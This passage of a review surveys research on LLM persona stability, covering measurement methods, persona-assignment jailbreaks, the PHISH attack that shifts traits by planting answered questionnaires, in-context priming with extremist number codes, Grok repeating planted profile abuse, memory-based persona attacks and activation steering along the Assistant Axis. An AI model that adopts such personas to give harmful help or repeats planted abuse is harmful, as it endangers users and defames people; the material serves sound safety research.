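Comparing embeddings works for any persona and needs no scoring rules, but the resulting number doesn't show what kind of change occurred. A worried student who calms down after good advice might score the same as one who starts giving the advice, though only the second has lost the persona. Embeddings also depend on wording. "I'm worried about the exam" and "I'm not worried about the exam" share almost every word and may lie close together, while a faithful paraphrase may lie further away.

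For these reasons, cosine drift is most useful for comparing two set-ups that differ in only one respect. Luo and Laban, for example, run 50 personas through three conversations each, with random sampling switched off, and change only how the software presents the earlier dialogue to the client. Any distortions from the embedding model should affect both versions about equally.

### Ordering the model to drop the persona

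A direct way to test how stable a persona is is to tell the model to drop it. Maiya and colleagues did this with eleven characters they had trained into small open-weight models. Each model answered 500 prompts normally, then answered them again under eight added instructions to forget any role-play and respond as its real self. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, predicted which of the eleven characters had written each reply. Its performance is reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions for a character that are correct with the share of that character's replies that it finds. A score of 1 means that the classifier still matches every reply to the right character.

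The test shows which character the model falls back on. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while models trained to have a character mostly kept it. A low score doesn't show that the model was weak or disobedient, since a model should be able to drop an assigned persona when the user asks.

In a variant, the original model, without character training, writes the first reply in its ordinary voice. The user then says "Tell me more", and the character-trained model has to continue a conversation that already suggests a different persona. After the full training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.95, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.86 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.95. After only the first stage, they scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, respectively.

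The classifier chooses from eleven labels, none of which is "ordinary assistant". A reply that has lapsed into the default voice therefore still receives some character's label, and for a mild character such as the loving one, that label may happen to be correct. The classifier may also rely on vocabulary, so if a poetic assistant kept its metaphors but lost its values, the classifier would probably still label its replies poetic.

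### Preferences inferred from choices

Maiya and colleagues' other measure infers a model's preferences from the traits it chooses to display, because a chatbot that describes itself as supportive may only be repeating how chatbots usually describe themselves. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, for instance "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one of them and not to reveal its choice. The model then replies to an ordinary user message, and a judge model decides which trait the reply displays.

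From 25,000 such replies, the researchers calculate an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players. In the usual formula, the probability that trait i wins against trait j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

where R is the trait's score. Traits with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Each trait takes part in roughly 330 comparisons, so the ranking doesn't depend on a handful of replies.

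Comparing the scores before and after training shows which traits rose or fell, including traits the developer never mentioned. For example, training toward the malicious character made models choose "argumentative" more often and "remorseful" less often. The scores can also show different models becoming more alike. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training toward the loving character.

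These choices concern manner, and the model makes them because a system prompt has asked it to. The scores are also relative, so a high score for "supportive" means only that the model prefers it to the other words on the list. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character replies used for training. If GLM interprets "gentle" oddly, the trained models would learn that interpretation and the judge would identify it as gentle. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based classifiers may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges as a check.

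### What questionnaire scores are worth

Han and colleagues found that self-reported traits barely predict behaviour, which is a problem for every measure that asks a model about itself. The problem is easy to overlook because post-trained models' answers seem to come from a settled character. When the researchers repeated Big Five questions, these models' answers varied 40% less than base models' answers. But when the researchers told the models to be self-controlled, self-reported self-control rose while risk-taking in a card game didn't reliably change. A before-and-after questionnaire could therefore record a large shift in a chatbot whose behaviour hasn't changed. The study covered only models that don't reason at length before they answer, and the result may differ for those that do.

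Personality scores may not be repeatable. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025) found that changing the order of the questions moved scores by an average of 20% of the measurement scale, or about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If half of such shifts were in an attacker's direction, STIR would be 10% with no attack, so a researcher has to keep the order fixed or average over many orders. Larger models were only slightly more consistent, and the paper's conference version reports standard deviations above 0.3 points on five-point scales even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. Letting a model reason first, or keeping earlier conversation in its context, sometimes increased the variation. Questionnaires written for language models gave no steadier scores. Misaligned personas varied more than the helpful assistant, so the personas of most concern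 for safety need the most repeated measurements.

Some earlier studies had more favourable results. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes one in which GPT-3.5 and the small model Alpaca-7B came close to human stability, and another in which larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave more reliable results. These findings may be compatible with the less favourable ones, since a model can answer related questions consistently within one test and still get a different total score when the questions are reordered.

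High repeatability across runs does not show that a persona is accurate or that it stays stable within a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a standard questionnaire on eating-disorder symptoms. Over 50 runs, the scores of five of the six models varied by only 2–4% of their average, and for 30% of question-condition combinations, every run gave the same answer. Yet the scores were higher than the published ones for the same cases, and in four of five models they rose over nine neutral exchanges.

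Self-report questionnaires can miss persona drift that observers detect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models playing strongly marked personas changed by an average of only 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18. Over the same turns, observer ratings of their behaviour fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

### When judges disagree

Scoring replies with a judge model avoids the weaknesses of self-report, but judges don't always agree. When Ding and colleagues compared judges on part of their data, the kappa was 0.42 and the rank correlation 0.75. Kappa measures how often two judges give the same score beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rank correlation measures how similarly they order the answers. The judges largely agreed on which answers were more assistant-like, but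 often disagreed on whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The drift gap is therefore safer for ranking models than for setting a pass mark.

Sandhan and colleagues report much better agreement between GPT-5 and their human raters, with a kappa of 0.81. But their raters had an easier task, because they knew which trait to look for and saw two replies to the same scenario, one from the original persona and one from a persona that the attack had tried to reverse. Agreement is likely to be lower for slight changes, which matter most for detecting drift early.

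Judges can also share a bias, for instance against swearing, which their agreement would hide. Ding and colleagues therefore used a program to count six features of each answer: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, definite choices, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The main pattern in these counts matched the judge's scores. In another test, they asked the model for a single line of code with no introduction, and a program checked whether it complied. Such checks don't depend on a judge's taste, but they still depend on the researchers' idea of an assistant. For example, the list of hedging phrases includes "as an AI", and answers of that kind score higher on the judge's scale. Measures based on a model's activations avoid scoring text, but they require access to the model's internals.

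### Therapy questions and the personas they bring out

A questionnaire becomes part of the model's context, so it can change the persona it is supposed to measure. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) cast ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude as psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist, asking questions from a public list of 100 for human clients and offering reassurance such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". Claude declined the role and said it had no feelings to report. The other three told life stories. Gemini compared pre-training to waking up in a room where a billion televisions were on, called its trainers "Strict Parents", and described its safety corrections as "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". None of the prompts had suggested that training was traumatic.

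The models then filled in psychological questionnaires, and their scores depended heavily on the format. ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 80 out of 80 for worry when it received one question at a time, but 16, the lowest possible score, when it received the whole questionnaire at once. When given a complete questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often identified the test and gave healthy answers. Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms even after identifying the test.

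In a controlled experiment with 100 sessions, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the interviewer's manner. Each session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety screen scored from 0 to 21.

| Interviewer's manner | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe human range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy (reflects and reframes each answer) | 14.0 | 96% |
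| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Sets boundaries and declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so recognising the test can't explain the difference.

These results suggest that the interviewer creates the anxious persona. Khadangi and colleagues conclude instead that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring way of talking about themselves that an interview brings out in either emotional or technical language. They don't claim that the models suffer. They base their conclusion on another 425 sessions, in which they counted motifs such as training, punishment, evaluation, constraint and fear of replacement. When they asked each question in a fresh chat, so that no story could build up, the total hardly changed (by 0.13 standard deviations), and the first answers contained 2.33 motifs on average with or without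 a continuing conversation. Telling the models partway through that the story was wrong didn't reduce the motifs. The same motifs appeared in a performance review with no therapist.

The motif count weakens this argument because it mixes expressions of distress with statements of fact. Chatbots are trained, evaluated and restricted, and an accurate answer about their past would mention this. In one condition, the researchers told the models to refer to themselves in the third person and avoid emotional language. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but constraints still came up in 99% of them, and the total score stayed almost the same. A stable total therefore shows that the models kept to the subject of their training, but not that they kept a stable sense of injury. The fresh chats cleared the earlier answers but kept the interview setting. The message that contradicted the story also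 mentioned training and punishment, and Khadangi and colleagues concede that this may have prompted the models to bring them up again.

The answers also depended on the model, as the same questions produced different characters. Gemini's answers contained more shame, Grok's more vigilance and ChatGPT's more talk of constraints, while Claude refused to take part. These differences must come from training or from how each company sets up its product. The persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues is compatible with both the effect of the questions and the differences between models. On this account, a sympathetic therapist makes a distressed persona more likely, and training determines what that persona is like. But the experiments don't show that the distressed client is the chatbot's real character and that the neutral interviews merely hid it.

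The effect of an interviewer's manner is also hard to predict. In an earlier experiment in the same series, a warmer interviewer made Gemini produce far fewer of the motifs. Khadangi and colleagues recommend testing a chatbot under several kinds of relationship with the user, since a neutral test would have found no anxiety in systems that describe themselves to a sympathetic user as anxious and ashamed. Different wording of the lead-in that Ding and colleagues put before each question, or of the system prompt that Maiya and colleagues use to offer two traits, might also have produced a different persona.

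## How user messages and planted text change the persona

Operators write the system prompt, but most of what a chatbot reads comes from other people. A customer using a bookshop's friendly help chatbot can openly tell it to play a bitter old bookseller who despises his customers. Hostile material can also build up in the conversation, for instance when a customer pastes in forty sneering messages about the shop and asks for a comment. Someone who never talks to the chatbot can also plant text where the chatbot will read it, such as an instruction in a book review for any AI that reads it to insult the author.

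### One stream of text

User messages and planted text can change a persona because the model receives them in the same sequence of tokens as its system prompt. Software joins the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any retrieved pages, with markers between the parts. Post-training teaches the model to give more weight to instructions after some markers than after others. But the model still computes each next token from the whole sequence, so a line in a retrieved review can influence the result despite the markers. After Grok's posts of July 2025, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Models follow their system prompts most of the time, but this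 is a learned tendency that other text can outweigh.

Openly assigning a character works through the model's training to follow instructions. Once the model has accepted the role, the most likely next words are those the character would say. Accumulated hostile material can change the persona without any instruction because, on the persona-selection account of Marks and colleagues, each line is evidence about who is speaking. When the model reads planted text, such as a sentence on a web page, it has to determine whether to report it or act on it, and it can get this wrong.

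### Assigning a character openly

Lu and colleagues measured how far an assigned character changes what a model will help with. They drew 1,100 pairs from an existing collection of attacks. Each pair has a system prompt that assigns a persona likely to comply and a question from one of 44 categories of harm. In one pair, the model plays a violent eco-extremist and is asked about disrupting businesses that damage the environment. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases. Without a persona, the rates were 0.5% to 4.5%. The model that judged the answers agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 samples, so scoring errors can't explain a gap that large.

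The rates would probably be lower for someone who can only type into a chat window, because Lu and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, where operators normally put their instructions, and the people who built the collection had chosen personas for their willingness to comply. "Harmful" also covers both expressed values and responses that are closer to practical help. As an author who wants women subjugated, Llama proposed laws giving husbands authority over their wives, while as the eco-extremist it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks.

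Another experiment in the same paper used a much wider range of characters. In the first turn, Qwen 3 32B took on one of 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question. With ten opening questions per role and 440 harmful ones, this makes about 1.2 million combinations. The further the model's activations had moved from the default assistant in the first turn, the more often its second answer was harmful. When the first answer stayed close to the default persona, harmful answers were very rare, so a user who asks for a role that moves the model away from it weakens a safeguard. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

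Mint's *Elon Musk’s X probes ‘racist, hate-filled’ content generated by Grok AI chatbot* reports, citing a Sky News investigation, that X users in March 2026 were asking Grok for "vulgar" remarks about religions and groups of football fans. Grok replied with racist abuse of Hinduism and Islam. It also repeated the long-discredited accusation that Liverpool supporters caused the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. A vulgar tone doesn't require a false account of a disaster. Some users may have asked for the abuse itself, but where they asked only for vulgarity, Grok changed its values and factual claims as well as its tone.

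### How Grok usually answers provocation

Reports like Mint's collect the worst replies. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of 182,707 public X threads from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts by users and Grok. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Obscene language was the largest category, with 150 replies, and the classifier flagged no threats.

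Three annotators then read all the flagged replies to see what had led to them. Grok was seldom toxic without some prompting, and two kinds of message stood out. In some threads, users assigned Grok a character. One asked it to translate an official message of condolence about heavy rains in Nepal, with curse words, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok did so and kept the message's offer of help to the victims. In other threads, Grok picked up the user's tone. One user swore at Grok and used a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water. Grok swore too, then correctly explained that heat acts on the proteins in muscle. In both cases, the user's message changed Grok's manner but not the substance of its reply. Migliarini and colleagues found no reply in which Grok complied with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions, and they consider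 it generally robust against direct abuse.

xAI blamed the posts of July 2025 partly on an instruction to reflect a post's tone, but Grok was crude to users well before then. In one of the flagged replies, Grok calls a user a "dipshit" and refers to 17 March as today. This doesn't prove that the tendency came from training. The lines that xAI revived in July were old ones, and some version of them may have been active in the spring.

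The 0.09% figure is a share of all Grok's roughly 400,000 replies, many of which answered questions about Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine or vaccine safety. The share of provocations that worked must be higher, possibly much higher. The sample also has gaps. Migliarini and colleagues point out that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and they halved their sampling rate during July and the first week of August.

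The classifier also flagged no attacks on anyone's identity, even though the period covered includes the day Grok praised Hitler. Those posts may have been deleted before the data was collected, or may have fallen outside the sample. A classifier may also miss a remark like "Every damn time", which contains no slur. @GrokSet is therefore weak evidence of how often Grok was bigoted, though it is decent evidence of how often Grok was crude.

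### Filling the conversation with another character's answers

The effect of accumulated text is hard to isolate in public threads, where nobody controls what comes before a reply. Sandhan and colleagues isolated it in the laboratory with an attack they call PHISH. The operator gives the model a persona in the system prompt. The attacker then sends a message containing personality questions with answers that suit the opposite character, but no instruction to change. The researchers test the model with similar questions that the attacker never sees.

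Across eight models and three questionnaires, PHISH moved the targeted traits by 23% to 96% of the maximum possible distance, the measure known as STIR. That is well above the 0% to 7% for unrelated text, so merely filling up the context isn't enough. The researchers also tried seven other methods, among them an open order to play the opposite character. The following figures come from the 44-question test, in per cent:

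| Model | Unrelated text | Open order to switch character | PHISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 62 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 32 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 74 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 81 | 70 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 2 | 71 | 71 |
| ChatHaruhi (role-play) | 7 | 38 | 45 |

Comparisons along a row are safer than down a column, because STIR depends on each model's starting scores. GPT-4o completely ignored the open order, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it against well-known attacks of that type, but it shifted almost all the way to the opposite character when the same change came as a list of answers. Resistance to one kind of pressure evidently doesn't carry over to another. Llama 4 Maverick shows the reverse pattern, which Sandhan and colleagues attribute to a weaker ability to learn from examples in its context.

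PHISH wasn't the strongest attack on o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. Methods that disguise an instruction by splitting it up or scrambling it reached 91%. Reasoning ability didn't protect the model and may have helped the attack, since a model has to decode a disguised instruction before it can follow it. ChatHaruhi's persona shifted less than the others' under most of the strong attacks. Its developers fine-tuned it on fixed characters, and it also bases its replies on passages it looks up, which Sandhan and colleagues think dilute the attacker's text.

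The effect also grows with repetition. In a test on GPT-4o, the researchers added five answered questions per turn and remeasured the personality as the conversation went on. The targeted trait kept moving away from the operator's setting and, with enough turns, could reach the opposite end of the scale.

An operator might not notice the attack, because it lowered accuracy by only 1 to 6 points on three benchmarks of mathematics and common-sense reasoning. A tutoring chatbot could go on solving equations correctly while its manner toward the pupil deteriorated. Sandhan and colleagues have in mind an outsider who gets text into other people's conversations, for example through compromised connected software. A user has a less obvious reason to attack his own tutor, since he would mostly harm himself.

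### A changed character or a copied pattern?

Because the planted text closely resembles the test, a high score may partly come from the model continuing the list rather than from a change of character.

Sandhan and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered. Using four models and ten planted questions, they tried to make an extraverted persona introverted. Questions about extraversion with introverted answers produced an effect of 100%. The effect fell to between 10% and 40% when the answers were random, and to between 1% and 10% when the questions concerned a different but related trait, such as agreeableness. It disappeared when everything was random. These results favour copying as the explanation, because a cold and quarrelsome character ought to be less sociable too, yet planted signs of coldness hardly changed the models' answers about sociability.

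The spillover between traits is evidence to the contrary. When the researchers targeted extraversion, neuroticism moved in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.88, against −0.36 in studies of people). Nine of the ten pairs of traits were more tightly linked in the models than in people. A model that copied only the answers about parties would not be expected to change its answers about worrying. However, a correlation measures how regularly two traits move together, not how far, so the effect on traits that the attacker leaves alone could still be small.

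Sandhan and colleagues argue that PHISH is more than ordinary in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its context. They compared it with text full of adjectives and metaphors that suggest the opposite character, and report that this text failed to shift the traits meaningfully. That is true of GPT-4o, where the effect stayed below 1%, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku the same text moved the traits by 35% to 39%. The comparison is also a poor test of the claim, because the descriptive text has no questions and answers to imitate and would be expected to do worse if the models were copying a format. In discussing the multi-turn test, the researchers themselves suggest that PHISH relies on mechanisms similar to in-context learning.

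The shift of up to 30% in the tutoring, mental health care and customer support scenarios is better evidence of a real change, because there the models wrote free text and had no list to continue. GPT-4o had the second-highest score on the 44-question test, but in the scenarios it and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the two more resistant models, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 were more vulnerable. It is therefore likely that much of the questionnaire effect is copying and that a smaller part carries over to how a chatbot treats people. None of the eight models is newer than 2025, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products of 2026.

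### Loaded numbers and newer models

Newer models still react to irrelevant examples in their context. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) tested three Claude models current in April 2026, listed here from least to most capable: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each prompt began with five examples of an assistant naming a number when asked to think of one, followed by an unrelated request to pick 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party.

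Only the numbers varied across the ten conditions, with 100 runs each and the numbers in random order. One condition had no examples, and another used numbers with no particular meaning. Others used lucky numbers, emergency telephone numbers, numbers from science fiction, or numbers that white supremacists use as codes. Another replaced the numbers with nonsense words. A program sorted the guests into categories and counted the "dark" ones, such as criminals, dictators and Nazis.

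Haiku's guest lists stayed the same whatever the numbers were. Sonnet's changed the most, and in a few runs the extremist codes led it to produce a guest list made up entirely of Nazi leaders. Opus also shifted toward authoritarian and morally ambiguous guests, but two to four times less than Sonnet, and it never produced a list made up entirely of Nazis. Nobody asked the models to be extreme, and the examples contained no instructions.

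Abram concludes that more capable models are more susceptible, reasoning that a small model lacks the cultural associations to connect the numbers with anything. This may be right about Haiku, but Opus is more capable than Sonnet and changed less. Abram suggests that Opus may recognise the examples as irrelevant, or may have stronger safeguards that stop the most extreme lists. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it covers only three models from one company, which differ in training as well as size.

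The meaning of the examples explains only part of the result. Sonnet's lists became somewhat darker with every kind of example, including the lucky numbers, so the mere presence of odd, irrelevant text had some effect. After the nonsense words, Sonnet abandoned the dinner party in about 40% of runs and wrote more nonsense. This shows that a capable model from 2026 can simply copy the kind of text it is given, which makes the copying explanation of PHISH more plausible too.

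A guest list is also an indirect measure of a persona. Someone might invite Napoleon out of curiosity, so listing a tyrant doesn't amount to endorsing him. Curiosity is a less plausible explanation for a list made up entirely of Nazi leaders, but such lists appeared only a few times. Jan Betley's team had earlier put up to 256 examples of insecure code into GPT-4o's context and found no broad change in behaviour. Abram used different material and different models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the effect depends heavily on the content of the examples.

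### Text that the chatbot finds by itself

Many chatbots read web pages, emails or social media profiles as they work. When someone hides an instruction in this material and the model follows it, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation.

News reports applied the term "prompt injection" to Grok in August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* says X users had discovered that Grok would repeat an account's profile text word for word if asked. They filled their profiles with abuse, including a baseless accusation that Musk watched child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination, and Grok posted these lines as public replies. An earlier IBTimes UK report, from 15 August, dates the posts to Tuesday 11 August. The posts soon disappeared, and X banned some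 of the accounts. TSN's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Futurism, also describes users getting the model to repeat claims from their own profiles.

The term fits only loosely, because the user openly told Grok to repeat the text and the profile only supplied the words. The reports show no change in Grok's manner or in how it described itself. When users asked about the accusation, Grok called it "pure system error, zero evidence or basis". In July 2025, by contrast, it had explained and defended its own antisemitic remark. The August posts are therefore evidence that Grok lacked a check on what it would repeat in public, not that it had taken on another character. Readers on X can easily miss this distinction, because the words appear under Grok's name and a screenshot can leave out the request.

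The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" comes from Grok. IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI or Musk, and Grok's account of its errors is no better evidence here than it was a year earlier.

Planted text can do more damage in products that carry material over between conversations. In *Persona Attack*, Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) built up instructions step by step in the memory of several widely used models. They report that these instructions increasingly outweighed the models' safety training, with success rates of up to 95% for some combinations. Abram describes another danger, in which one person contaminates a shared context and someone else unknowingly gets the altered answers. The dinner-party experiment didn't test either danger, because every run started from a fresh prompt.

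## How models represent personas internally

It is often hard to tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether hostile text has changed its character or only given it a pattern to copy. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. In the open-weight models studied so far, these numbers differ systematically between the default persona and assigned ones, and altering them can make a model invent a new identity.

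### Activations and directions

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer uses the list to compute changes, which it adds to the numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Training sets the model's weights, which stay the same in every conversation, but the activations are new for each token and depend on the text.

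Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that in every layer, components called attention heads fetch information the model computed for earlier tokens and add it to the list of numbers for the current token. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token that follows 100 others, it draws on 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. A line at the top of the context, such as "You are a pirate", can therefore affect every later word.

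A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a map, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in this space. Many directions turn out to correspond to something people can name, such as a particular athlete or a tone of voice. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction v of length 1, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

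projection = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token and v were (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (3, 1) would have a projection of 3.0 onto v. If the user's next message led to an activation of (1, 2), the projection would fall to 2.0, so the activation would have moved back along v.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. Luo and Laban apply the same measure to a simulated client's answers. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 therefore means that two directions are much more similar than chance would make them, although the angle between them is still wide.

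A direction that tracks a persona may still play no part in producing it. To test this, researchers steer the model. While it writes, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations,

h ← h + α · v,

and see whether its behaviour changes. A positive α pushes the model along the arrow and a negative α pushes it the other way.

### Building the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction that separates a model's default persona from other characters. Lu and colleagues published work on it in January 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the same year. They studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

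The researchers began with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, compiled with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Each role had five system prompts, which they combined with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. A judge model filtered out the answers that didn't express the role.

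For the remaining answers, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token the model had written. Averaging over so many questions cancels most of the content specific to any one answer and leaves what the answers have in common. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model had played the role fully in some answers and still called itself an AI while playing it in others. The researchers got a vector for the default assistant from another 1,200 answers to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

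Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It took four of these directions, or components, to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama, which is very few given that each vector contains thousands of numbers. Lu and colleagues call the space that the components span "persona space".

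In all three models, the first component runs from characters like the bard and the ghost to roles like the reviewer and the consultant. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agree less on the other components. The second separates collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, from individuals in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. The default assistant lies 3% of the way in from one end of the first component and somewhere in the middle of the next nine.

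The first component thus seems to measure how much a character resembles the assistant. Lu and colleagues define the axis itself more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the vectors r₁ … rₙ for fully played roles:

Assistant Axis = h̄(default) − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

At the middle layer, this direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component. The subtraction is recommended for other models because their first component may not always be about the assistant.

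The result could depend on the list of roles. If a list contains many office jobs and many monsters, the largest difference will probably be between those two groups. However, when the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component again ran from traits one expects of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter. In ordinary chat replies, persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

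### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues used Gemma, whose base model is also public, to test whether post-training creates the axis. They ran the base model on answers generated by the post-trained version, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. However, the two models should represent the text similarly, because one is a further-trained copy of the other and both processed identical text. The high cosines are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the axis existed before post-training.

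Steering the base models gave better evidence. A base model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence such as "My job is to" and let it continue. When they steered Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B toward the assistant end of the axis, the continuations more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis apparently first represents a difference between kinds of people in the training text. Post-training then places the assistant at the helpful, professional end and adds further associations, including being an AI.

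### Steering toward and away from the assistant

For the main steering test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Unsteered models usually play these roles while saying they are AIs. The researchers asked each model five questions about itself, including its name and where it came from, and steered it away from the assistant end as it answered.

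With moderate steering, the models more often stopped mentioning that they were AIs. When prompted to play an economist, Qwen wrote that it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Gemma more often produced nonhuman identities, with software-like or mystical names, while Llama produced human and nonhuman ones about equally often. The system prompts supplied the professions, but the models made up the names and histories.

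With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma, and sometimes Qwen, also shifted to a theatrical, mystical style. Gemma, told to act as a judge, described itself as the gavel, forged in a "Legal Forge". Qwen's debugger was now named C-17 and prayed to a god of code. In its account of the work, Anthropic suggests that this style may be "average role-playing" at its extreme. A simpler explanation is that pushing a model away from the assistant pushes it toward the average of the listed characters, which include ghosts, oracles and prophets. Very strong steering also takes activations outside the range the model normally produces, so the resulting text is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use.

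Steering toward the assistant end had the opposite effect. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the 1,100 attacks that had mostly drawn harmful answers from these models, harmful answers became significantly rarer. Refusals rose only slightly in some models. Usually, the model still discussed the topic but gave harmless advice. For example, when asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, Llama's eco-extremist persona now suggested boycotts and reports to the regulator.

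A second group, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), obtained similar results in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They then ran a well-known persona attack in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the harmful requests. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced this to 23%, while steering away raised it to 58%. Steering away had little effect in both studies, presumably because the attack had already moved the model most of the way in that direction.

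### What distance from the assistant can and cannot show

If a model's safeguards depend on its being near the assistant end, it should be more willing to do harm when it has moved away. The test in which Qwen first played one of the 275 roles only partly supports this, because Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon than as the angel, even though both roles were about the same distance from the assistant end.

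The axis doesn't separate them because projecting onto it reduces several thousand numbers to one. The difference between good and bad characters must lie in other directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) looks for such directions by comparing honest personas with deceptive ones and sycophantic personas with their opposites. In both cases, the two groups separated clearly, and the default assistant lay close to the honest, harmless characters. A monitor that checked both a model's distance from the assistant and its position along one of these directions should make fewer mistakes about angels.

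The same caution applies to style. Lu and colleagues compared the default assistant with each of their 240 trait vectors, and these were the closest and most distant traits:

| Model | Most like the default assistant | Least like it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
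| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

Llama's list of distant traits closely resembles the voice xAI wanted for Grok. The data are compatible with the idea that an operator who asks for an edgy chatbot moves it out of the region where it is safe, but they don't establish it. Meta trained Llama to be polite, so a rude voice would be far from its default even if its values stayed the same. Gemma's most distant traits include "poetic" and "romantic", so a trait can be far from the default without being unsafe. Lu and colleagues also didn't test whether telling a model only to be sarcastic makes it more willing to help with harmful requests. And Grok wasn't among their models, so its default persona may lie somewhere else.

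### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its default persona, while a persona vector measures a single trait. Runjin Chen, Owain Evans and colleagues introduced the persona vector method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Lu and colleagues adapted it for the roles they studied.

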